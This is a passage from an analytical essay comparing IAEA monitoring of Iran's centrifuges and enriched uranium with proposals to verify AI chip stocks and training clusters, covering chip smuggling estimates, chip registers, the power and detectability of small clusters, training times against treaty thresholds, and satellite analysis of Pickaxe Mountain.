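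The wars of 2025 and 2026 may have made Iran more dependent on imports again. War on the Rocks' *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* reports that Israeli and American strikes hit Iranian plants that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium, but the article is about missiles, and those plants may not have supplied centrifuge workshops. Iran can evidently still buy abroad. Financial Express' *MOD 346428* describes a Reuters investigation that traced $2.3 billion of imports between January 2025 and June 2026 to one agency linked to the defence ministry. The wider network's purchases included precision machinery.

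### How the IAEA lost count of centrifuges

For five years under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the IAEA monitored Iran's centrifuge production as well as its enrichment plants. It continuously watched the equipment Iran used to make rotor tubes and bellows, the joints between the tubes. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so an inspector who counts rotors as they leave the workshop can work out the maximum number of centrifuges the state could have, wherever it installs them.

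Iran stopped applying the agreement in February 2021. It temporarily let the agency's cameras and other instruments keep running but withheld the recordings, promising to hand them over at an unspecified date. This arrangement lapsed on 24 June 2021, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reports that Iran let inspectors service their equipment that September everywhere except a component workshop at Karaj, which Iran said was still under a security investigation. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement.

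The IAEA says it has permanently lost "continuity of knowledge" of centrifuge production, an unbroken record of how many machines Iran has made. In June 2026 it could not provide any information about Iran's current stock of centrifuges or say whether Iran was still making them. If inspectors returned, they could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they would have no independent total to compare with their count.

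A small discrepancy would matter because 1,080 centrifuges producing 5 SWU a year each could make one bomb's worth of uranium annually, and that number is only about 7 per cent of the advanced centrifuges the Institute believed Iran had installed. Iran claims its IR-6 centrifuge produces twice the 5 SWU assumed here.

Bombing doesn't solve this problem. The June 2025 strikes hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan, but Iran could already have moved any unrecorded centrifuges made there in the previous four years. According to Crisis Group, Grossi confirmed at the time that Iran had also started building an underground assembly plant after sabotage at Natanz in July 2020.

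### How a state gets AI chips

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sends its designs to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. Samsung and Intel also run advanced fabs. All three depend on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

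AI chips also need memory that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. They use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. Another factory has to join the processor and memory in one package, a difficult step that has at times limited how many AI chips the industry could produce.

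More suppliers are involved in the later stages. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn build servers around the chips, and others provide network switches, cables, power equipment and cooling. Ordinary data centres buy much of the same equipment, so an analyst learns less from an order for chillers than from an order for thousands of AI chips, much as an inspector learns less from a vacuum pump than from a finished centrifuge rotor.

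Copying a design, as Iran did with the centrifuge, would not work for AI chips. Khan's drawings showed a mechanical device that a workshop could make with good metal and good machine tools. Even a bad copy enriched some uranium, and Iran could compensate by building more of them. The design of an AI chip is much less useful to a state with no advanced fab. A new fab costs billions of dollars and needs specialised machines from several countries and engineers who can get enough working chips from each wafer. The state would also need a supply of high-bandwidth memory.

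### What China can make

China has come closest to reproducing the chain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate the country's stock of Huawei Ascend chips, which have been in production since early 2024:

- Ascend 910B: about 600,000 chips, equal to 202,000 H100s
- Ascend 910C: about 650,000 chips, equal to 499,000 H100s
- Total: about 700,000 H100-equivalents

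ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers together have produced about 20 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is 3.5 per cent of that. If Nvidia accounted for only half the world total, which is probably too low, Huawei would have produced about 7 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures are cumulative, so they don't show how quickly Huawei's annual output is growing.

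Other Chinese designers, including Alibaba and Baidu, bring the domestic total to about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Useful computing power may be lower, because ChinaTalk counts peak operations per second and notes considerable doubt about whether Chinese chips achieve their advertised performance.

China can't match Nvidia, but it could still fill a secret cluster with its own chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 14 per cent of Huawei's estimated production. Since China makes these chips at home, neither Nvidia's sales records nor a count of shipments from Taiwan would include them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and they could lose it as they lost access to Iran's workshops. A state with no advanced chip industry would have to buy or smuggle its chips from abroad.

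### Chips that got past export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later and in April 2025 restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the middle estimate, the smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's, and would be enough to fill the hall at Fordow three times with the dense racks described earlier.

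Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways, one of which starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted, nearly nine-tenths of them in two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000.

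Epoch AI first discounted these allegations, since most are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled up the total to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. Rough midpoints show how the calculation works:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Supermicro: 141,000 alleged, three-quarters assumed to be diverted to China | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 111,000 alleged, half assumed to be diverted to China | 55,000 |
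| Other cases | 30,000 |
| Total | 191,000 |
| After a further 20 per cent reduction for inaccurate reports | 153,000 |
| If those cases are 25 per cent of all smuggling | 610,000 |

The full simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, gives a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that the known cases represent. The total in the table would be about 190,000 if that rate were 80 per cent, and about 1.5 million if it were 10 per cent. Epoch AI has no direct evidence of the rate. It chose 25 per cent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

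The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. Journalists have found dozens of sellers, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by annual sales per seller (204 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for chips that bypass these intermediaries. For example, 75 sellers with annual sales of 1,500 chips each would account for about 112,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

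Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval. This would be justified if the estimates were independent, but they may share errors, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents offers limited support because it started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, which also inspired Epoch AI's model of the black market. Such estimates are also sensitive to new cases. News of the Supermicro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

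Still, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is enough for two or three clusters of 100,000 H100s. This is strong evidence that sellers and governments lost track of chips on a large scale, but weaker evidence that a state could assemble them in secret. Many of the known orders were for hundreds of chips at a time, and ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are very useful in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. The smugglers were also evading American rules and did not need to hide from the Chinese government. Selling these chips is legal in China, so the sellers could advertise.

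### Four differences between centrifuges and chips

| | Gas centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of makers | Several national programmes and Urenco; ordinary workshops can make many parts | A few designers, who rely mostly on TSMC and three memory makers |
| Home production | Iran managed it, starting from stolen designs | China does it on a much smaller scale than Nvidia |
| Traceability of each item | Poor when a state makes its own | Good in principle, but nobody keeps a common register |
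| Fresh supply for a working stock | Uranium feed and replacement machines | Electricity and some spare chips |

The first three properties make chips easier to control than centrifuges, at least outside China. The need for fresh supply, however, makes a centrifuge plant harder to hide than a cluster. A secret centrifuge plant needs a secret source of uranium, as foreign officials realised when Iran declared Fordow, whereas a cluster needs no such material. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 2,000 during the 145-day run described earlier. The owner could buy that many spares at the start and might then make no further chip purchases that anyone could notice.

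Sellers already have some means of tracing chips. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was so large that Nvidia required its staff to visit the site and check the installation. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order as a smuggling case. A visit to check that equipment works does not establish who owns it or whether it is still there a year later.

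### Accounting for uranium and for chips

The IAEA keeps track of uranium by mass. Over any period, inspectors compare what should be at a plant with what they measure:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At Natanz, for example, Iran fed 10,395 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the cascades and took out 924 kg of product, so about 9,471 kg should have come out as tails, apart from small amounts left in the equipment. Inspectors can also check the uranium-235 content of the tails, which should have been about 0.44 per cent if the product was enriched to 3.5 per cent. An operator who secretly removed some enriched product would have to falsify both the weight and the composition of what remained.

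The system can be very precise while inspectors have access. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. It has since lost track of where this material is, and in November 2026 it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. If inspectors regain access, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the June 2025 estimate, but they have no comparable baseline for centrifuges made since 2021.

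Chips should be easier to account for than uranium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without the measurement errors that come with weighing gas and solids in a large plant. They could also check a register by sampling. If an owner has removed a fraction f of the registered chips, the chance that at least one is missing from a random sample of n is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

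If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 37 per cent are missing, the shortfall reported at Megaspeed, a sample of seven would be enough. Inspectors would have to choose the serial numbers themselves, prevent the owner from moving chips between sites during the check, and have a way to detect false serial numbers.

No comparable system exists for AI chips. Nvidia compared Megaspeed's imports with the equipment it found, but it was a private company checking a customer and lacked an inspectorate's powers. A 37 per cent discrepancy in enriched uranium would cause an international crisis.

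### Tracking chips instead of looking for buildings

One argument for tracking chips is that few factories make them. An inspectorate could record each chip as it leaves the factory, require its owner to report every sale, move and disposal, and then compare the number of chips made with the number that owners can show to inspectors. A shortfall would reveal that chips were missing even if no one had found the building that held them. An analyst who searches for buildings instead still has to establish what is inside any they find.

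Tracking would also cover clusters that a search by power use could miss, such as small clusters, clusters inside power stations and, as Scher and Thiergart point out, clusters that share a training run.

The IAEA's experience with rotors supports this approach but also shows how it can fail. Iran was able to end the monitoring because the workshops were on its own territory. Most states could not end a chip register this way, because the factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and other countries, but China could for the chips it makes itself. States without factories might also object that a register would give the producing countries a detailed list of their computing power, including chips in military use.

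The register would need to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, though the estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit such access. A government might therefore train a forbidden model on chips whose location the register had recorded correctly.

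The most serious objection is that the world already has about 20 million H100-equivalents that no register covers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 0.5 per cent of that stock. An inspectorate could ask companies for their sales records and require owners to declare their chips, but the records become unreliable once chips pass through brokers and shell companies. If Epoch AI is right, smugglers have moved several times as many chips as a hidden cluster of this size would need. If a register began now, inspectors would have no reliable total to check declarations against, the same problem the IAEA has with Iran's centrifuges.

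Supporters can reply that chips sold before the register began will matter less over time. Chips fail, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, the older chips would provide at most an eighth of it after three years. Starting the register early would also limit the number of untracked chips, even if it could not recover those already missing.

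This reply works better for a race than for a fixed limit. In a race, a hidden cluster of old chips falls behind as rivals buy new ones. But if an agreement prohibits training runs above a certain size, 100,000 old H100s can exceed the limit just as easily in three years, provided enough of them still work. Better algorithms may even let them train a more capable model. An agreement that restricts the production of new chips would also slow the growth in computing power, so the old chips would matter for longer. Inspectors would then need other ways to find the unregistered chips, including searching for the buildings that house them.

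## The size at which a cluster resembles an enrichment hall

The electricity for Fordow's centrifuges could power a cluster of at most about 330 H100s, and the electricity for Natanz as fully designed could power about 5,600. Clusters of this size would be as hard to find by their power use or heat as the enrichment plants. Whether inspectors need to find them depends on what a few hundred or a few thousand chips can do.

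### Clusters with the power of Fordow and Natanz

These numbers come from dividing each plant's power by 1,800 watts, the earlier figure for an H100 with its share of servers, network and cooling. Fordow's lowest power estimate, 15 kW, would run only eight chips, or one server. At Koopmanschap and Barten's 1,000 watts per chip, the totals rise to 600 chips for Fordow's highest estimate and 10,000 for Natanz. The dense racks described earlier need only about 800 watts per H100-equivalent, which would raise the totals to 750 and 12,500.

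| | Power | H100-equivalents | Data centres at least as large (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, low estimate | 15 kW | 8 | Below the published range |
| Fordow, high estimate | 600 kW | 330 | 4,900 |
| Cluster of 1,000 | 1.8 MW | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Natanz, centrifuges installed by 2025 | 3.7 MW | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Cluster of 5,000 | 9 MW | 5,000 | 700 |
| Natanz, full design | 10 MW | 5,600 | 670 |
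| Cluster of 10,000 | 18 MW | 10,000 | 440 |
| Cluster of 100,000 | 180 MW | 100,000 | 90 |

The last column starts from the earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. That range has a 70 per cent chance of containing the true number. In the same study, the estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW was 10,000 to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten say only that there must be between 1,325 and 30,000 above 1 MW. That lower bound is too high if the true number above 10 MW is closer to 335.

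To fill the gap, the table uses a curve through the middle of both ranges, on which the count falls by about 39 per cent each time the power doubles. The results are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the bottom row extends the curve well beyond the data. The counts are probably too low for 2026, since companies have built many data centres since 2023. They also leave out other kinds of building with a similar load, which are the larger problem at Fordow's size.

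The cooling equipment outside the building also changes with size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is cooled by cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. A cluster with Fordow's highest estimated power would have between 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents.

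A little experimental evidence supports a cut-off near 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the smallest detectable site rests on this one analysis. The figure also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the cut-off is right, a cluster with the power of the full Natanz design would be about the smallest that satellites could reliably detect, and one with the power that Natanz's centrifuges used in practice would be too small.

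### What those clusters could train

At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Laws and proposed treaties set their thresholds in total operations, so dividing a threshold by the number of operations a cluster performs each day gives the days it needs to reach that threshold.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several of these thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who use more than 10^26. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, proposed a treaty in 2025 that would ban training above 10^24. The last column below shows the illustrative frontier run used earlier.

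| Cluster | 10^24 (MIRI's proposed ban) | 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 10^26 (SB 53) | 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow's highest estimated power, 330 chips | 87 days | 2.4 years | 24 years | 119 years |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 40 years |
| 5,000 chips | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months | 7.9 years |
| Natanz's full design power, 5,600 chips | 5 days | 52 days | 17 months | 7.1 years |
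| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |

A cluster with Fordow's power could therefore break the strictest proposed treaty in three months, but would need decades to train a model at today's frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so a model of that size would be long outdated by the time the Fordow-sized cluster finished training it.

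Older models, and those that need less computation, would take less time to train. Rahman gives training totals of 3.3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model, and about 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. The Fordow-sized cluster could perform the first total in under ten months and the second in five years. A cluster with Natanz's full design power would need less than three weeks for the first and less than four months for the second. Specialised models can also be a concern with much less training computation. An American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. At Fordow's highest estimated power, a cluster could perform 10^23 operations in nine days.

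Better chips and algorithms shorten these times. On Fordow's 600 kW, a run of 10^26 operations would take under 11 years with the dense racks, instead of 24. If better algorithms also reached the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the cluster would need about 13 months. Open developers would get the same improvements, but a cheat only has to exceed the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the limit has to fall as algorithms improve, which would bring ever smaller sites under the treaty.

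Some proposals also regulate clusters by size, whatever they have trained. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would require licenses for clusters above 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at peak speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a stricter rule in MIRI's own treaty, which would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit leaves some margin if one such cluster works alone. But to enforce the rule, inspectors would have to find clusters just over the limit, which draw about 29 kW. That is near the bottom of the estimated range for Fordow and less than many restaurants draw.

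### The dispute over small sites

Rahman argues that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they use too much power and space. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives further reasons to expect a secret project to fail. Building superintelligence would need a huge workforce, any of whom could leak, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out even if no one did.

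Scher and Thiergart expect a state that violates an agreement to do so covertly, and they think monitoring may need to cover data centres as small as about 5,000 chips. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, with some loss of efficiency. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would hold as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster, and each would draw slightly less power than the full design for Natanz.

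These positions are compatible because Rahman's claim is about single large sites. The same paper says that if an owner split a frontier-scale cluster into pieces below the monitoring threshold, heat and electricity use would not reveal them. Inspectors would have to monitor network traffic or visit. Even if they found one piece, they might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

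The main disagreement is over single, medium-sized sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. They do not think inspectors could rule out a deliberately hidden site with even 100,000 with full confidence, although hiding that many would be difficult. This claim is weaker than Rahman's, and the Iranian cases fit it better. Intelligence services eventually identified both plants, but their confidence came from sources that analysts cannot count on having everywhere. A 180 MW site still looks hard to hide, given the substation, the cooling equipment and the number of people involved.

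Dividing a cluster makes each part less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose each of twenty sites has a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty stay secret all year is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. That falls to 12 per cent if each site's chance of discovery is 10 per cent, and rises to 82 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Real sites would share suppliers, staff and a network, so their chances of discovery would not be independent. A mistake involving any of these could expose several sites at once, while a shared disguise that worked would protect them all.

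Chip records set a loose upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller companies. They expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which was not meant to cover small ones, has located only 15 per cent of the total.

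MIRI's reply to the problem of scattered sites relies mainly on people and records:

- When the treaty took effect, governments would locate existing chips and move them to monitored sites, which would leave few to hide.
- Researchers who reported secret work would receive rewards and legal protection.
- The United States and China could demand inspections, either at random or where they suspected a violation.

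MIRI has also tightened its definition of a cluster that owners must register, so that it now counts memory as well as speed. It calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Rahman also suggests forensic accounting, which could uncover large purchases that the buyer's declared business does not explain.

MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit every one. This is persuasive for sites below the registration limit, but less so for a state that secretly runs twenty larger ones. Each would be illegal from the start, but the project would need far fewer locations and probably fewer people. MIRI's other measures would still apply to these sites, as would the ordinary methods for finding a site the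 size of Natanz. An inspectorate that prepared only for giant data centres and thousands of tiny ones could miss sites of this size.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting how fast data can leave declared sites. A slow connection can carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger exchanges that joint training requires. This would stop a permitted data centre from secretly contributing to a forbidden run, but it would not affect sites that inspectors don't know about.

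### A hidden project with too little computing power

A state that kept a cluster hidden might still gain little from it, argues the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. They would then delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than the group otherwise expects. The plan would fail if either government could win the race in secret, so the group modelled a Chinese attempt to do so.

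The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives a central estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States enforces the agreement competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent. That is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is better read as a pessimistic case.

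In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is a small share of the scenario's world total at the start of 2029, about 200 million, which is ten times today's total, but it is roughly as many H100s as Colossus 2 could power. The project could finish the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about a month. Even if chips by then needed only 200 watts per H100-equivalent, it would draw 100 MW, ten times the power of the full design for Natanz. The scenario puts the project under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply power and cooling water.

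According to the AI Futures Project, this would not be enough to win, because AI progress depends heavily on computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. A member of the project says in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the hidden effort would have about a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' computing power before the agreement. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because their owners would monitor requests. The project gives the secret effort about a 10 per cent chance of producing AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. It considers a breakdown of the agreement a greater danger, at about 50 per cent. Alexander says that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

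The estimate depends on when the agreement starts, which in the scenario is about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The project would be much more worried about hidden efforts if the agreement began after that point, since a secret laboratory would already have capable AI researchers when the restrictions took effect.

New algorithms spread to hidden projects much more easily than chips do, so the plan lets legal computing power grow while it restricts research into better algorithms. A reader objected that a few million H100-equivalents would be ample if someone discovered how to build a brain-like system. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of a single H100. If such an algorithm existed, even a cluster that drew as much power as Fordow could run a few hundred of these systems, and searching for large sites would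 be nearly pointless.

A member of the project answered that sudden improvements that need far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This argument is fair for the next few years but weaker for an agreement meant to last until 2040. Another commenter, in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research because of the risk of such improvements. Kokotajlo's plan instead requires research to be public, so that no one can hide a breakthrough. He is open to stricter limits but worries that they would hurt public debate about the risks.

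The percentages are best treated as informed guesses by people who favour the plan. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain substantially uncertain, and it asks others to improve the analysis. The numbers are less sound than the argument behind them, which is that a project with a small share of the world's computing power will usually fall behind if everyone else keeps working.

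As with old chips, this applies to a race, not a fixed limit. Under a treaty that stopped large-scale training everywhere, as MIRI proposes, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could keep training slowly for years and end up ahead. It is therefore worth searching for smaller clusters under a full halt than under an agreement that lets declared clusters grow. The owner would still have to turn a better model into military or economic power, and if that required factories or weapons, others might notice those instead.

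### Starting with 60 per cent uranium or a trained model

The calculations so far assume that the owner starts from nothing, but Iran did not have to, and neither would most AI projects. Iran's declared plants had already enriched a stock of uranium to 60 per cent. Turning that into a bomb's worth takes only about 60 more SWU, just over 1 per cent of the work needed from natural uranium. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg in June 2025, enough for about nine significant quantities. One cascade of 164 P-2 machines, drawing about 33 kW, could finish enriching the whole stock in roughly eight months.

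The same power would run 18 H100s, which could perform 10^23 operations in about five months. MIRI's treaty sets this as the limit for further training of an existing model, a tenth of its limit for training from scratch. A cluster with Fordow's highest estimated power would reach 10^23 operations in nine days, and one with Natanz's full design power would do so in half a day.

In both uranium enrichment and AI training, a large facility that inspectors know about can do most of the work, and a small secret one can finish it. A state could comply with an agreement for years while accumulating partly enriched uranium or training a permitted model. If it then decided to cheat, it would have to do much less work in secret than a complete programme requires. To estimate the smallest site worth finding, an analyst therefore has to know what material or models the state already has.

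The saving is much more predictable for uranium than for AI models. The separative-work formula gives the remaining effort exactly, and the target stays at about 90 per cent. No such formula exists for models. A modest amount of further training may remove a model's safeguards or adapt it to a particular task, but it may not produce abilities far beyond the original's. MIRI's factor of ten is a policy choice, and nobody has measured how much further training each dangerous ability requires. A state that wanted a new frontier model might still have to train it from scratch and supply all the power that requires.

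The starting material is also much harder to control for AI. Inspectors with access to Iran's uranium can look for a shortfall, because each kilogram can be used only once. Copying a model's parameters leaves the original intact, and developers have published the parameters of many capable models for anyone to download. If someone adapted one of these models on a hidden cluster, inspectors would have no missing stock to trace.

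## Judging a suspected underground site

When inspectors can't account for a state's chips or centrifuges, analysts have to judge particular sites, including unexplained tunnels. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security described a new tunnel near Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, the newer tunnel complex beside Natanz. Its function was unclear, but "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out", according to the Institute's report, quoted in The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility*. The same is true of almost any tunnel in Iran, so analysts need observations that rule out some possible uses.

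### The order of questions

Analysts can reasonably start with the site's power supply and cooling, because they can look for both from outside without the owner's consent, and neither an enrichment plant nor a cluster can run without them. They can then examine what goes into the site and who works there, which take longer to observe and are easier to disguise. They can consider what access inspectors can demand last, because it depends on a treaty and on the owner's willingness to honour it.

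| What the analyst finds | What it rules out for enrichment | What it rules out for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A power supply of 1 MW at most | Very little: 1 MW could run a plant that makes four bombs' worth a year | More than about 550 H100s |
| No cooling equipment outside and no large body of water | Very little | More than a few thousand H100s |
| No deliveries except building materials | A working plant, unless the uranium arrived earlier | A working cluster, unless the chips arrived earlier |
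| Only builders at work | A plant in full operation | A cluster in full operation |
| An empty hall, seen by inspectors | A plant that ran there in the past, if careful sampling finds no uranium | Only a cluster that is there on the day |

The power supply is the best way to tell a training cluster from an enrichment hall. A small supply rules out a large cluster, provided the analyst has found all of it, including buried cables and any generators inside the mountain. A large supply doesn't prove there is a cluster, since it could serve a smelter or a military headquarters instead. It doesn't rule out centrifuges either, because they could share the site with something that uses far more power.

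Analysts can check the power estimate against how much heat the site can remove. If a site seems to have electricity for 50,000 chips but cooling for 500, it probably isn't running 50,000 chips. A generator hidden in a tunnel would produce exhaust and more heat.

Deliveries are a weaker clue for AI than for enrichment, because chips need to arrive only once. If each lorry carried 50 servers with eight chips each, 10,000 H100s would arrive in 25 loads, which a satellite passing a few times a week could easily miss. Transformers and chillers are easier to spot because they are bulkier and stay in place.

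The number of staff at a site is also a weaker clue for AI clusters than for enrichment plants. An enrichment plant needs technicians on site, but researchers can use an AI cluster from another city, so a site with a nearly empty car park could still hold a cluster.

### Following the work at Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain is about two kilometres south of Natanz. In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, broke out in the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's nuclear programme, promised a larger and more modern replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

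Sources disagree about when outsiders first reported the work. The Jerusalem Post says that it and the Institute for Science and International Security revealed the site in early 2022. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* says that analysts at Stanford University first described it to the *New York Times* in December 2020. Both dates look too late, because the Institute's *Iran*, a dated list of its satellite studies, includes one from 7 October 2020 on possible preparations for the new plant and another from 30 October on the construction. The Institute first identified the entrances with certainty in January 2021, in *Update on Natanz* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2021).

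The Stanford group estimated that construction began between 30 August and 14 September 2020, so the Institute noticed likely preparations within about six weeks. But Iran had announced the project and its rough location, which gave analysts much more help than anyone had at Fordow.

The Stanford analysts tracked the workforce by using Orbital Insight's software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. The images covered the car park outside Natanz and a construction support area to the south. The number of vehicles at the new site rose ninefold in the first three months and dropped in the spring of 2021. By then Iran had also hardened the roads and built another car park. The analysts concluded that most of the facility was complete and that Iran might start assembling centrifuges there in 18 months to two years, or by mid-2023.

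That forecast was off by at least three years. In April 2025, *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard) said Iran might finish that year or the next. In July 2026, *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain* (Albright) judged that the site was still not operating. The vehicle count seems to have reflected a real change in the pace of work, but it couldn't show how long the rest would take. Water has been running out of one of the eastern tunnels, which may indicate difficult rock and partly explain the delay, according to *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso).

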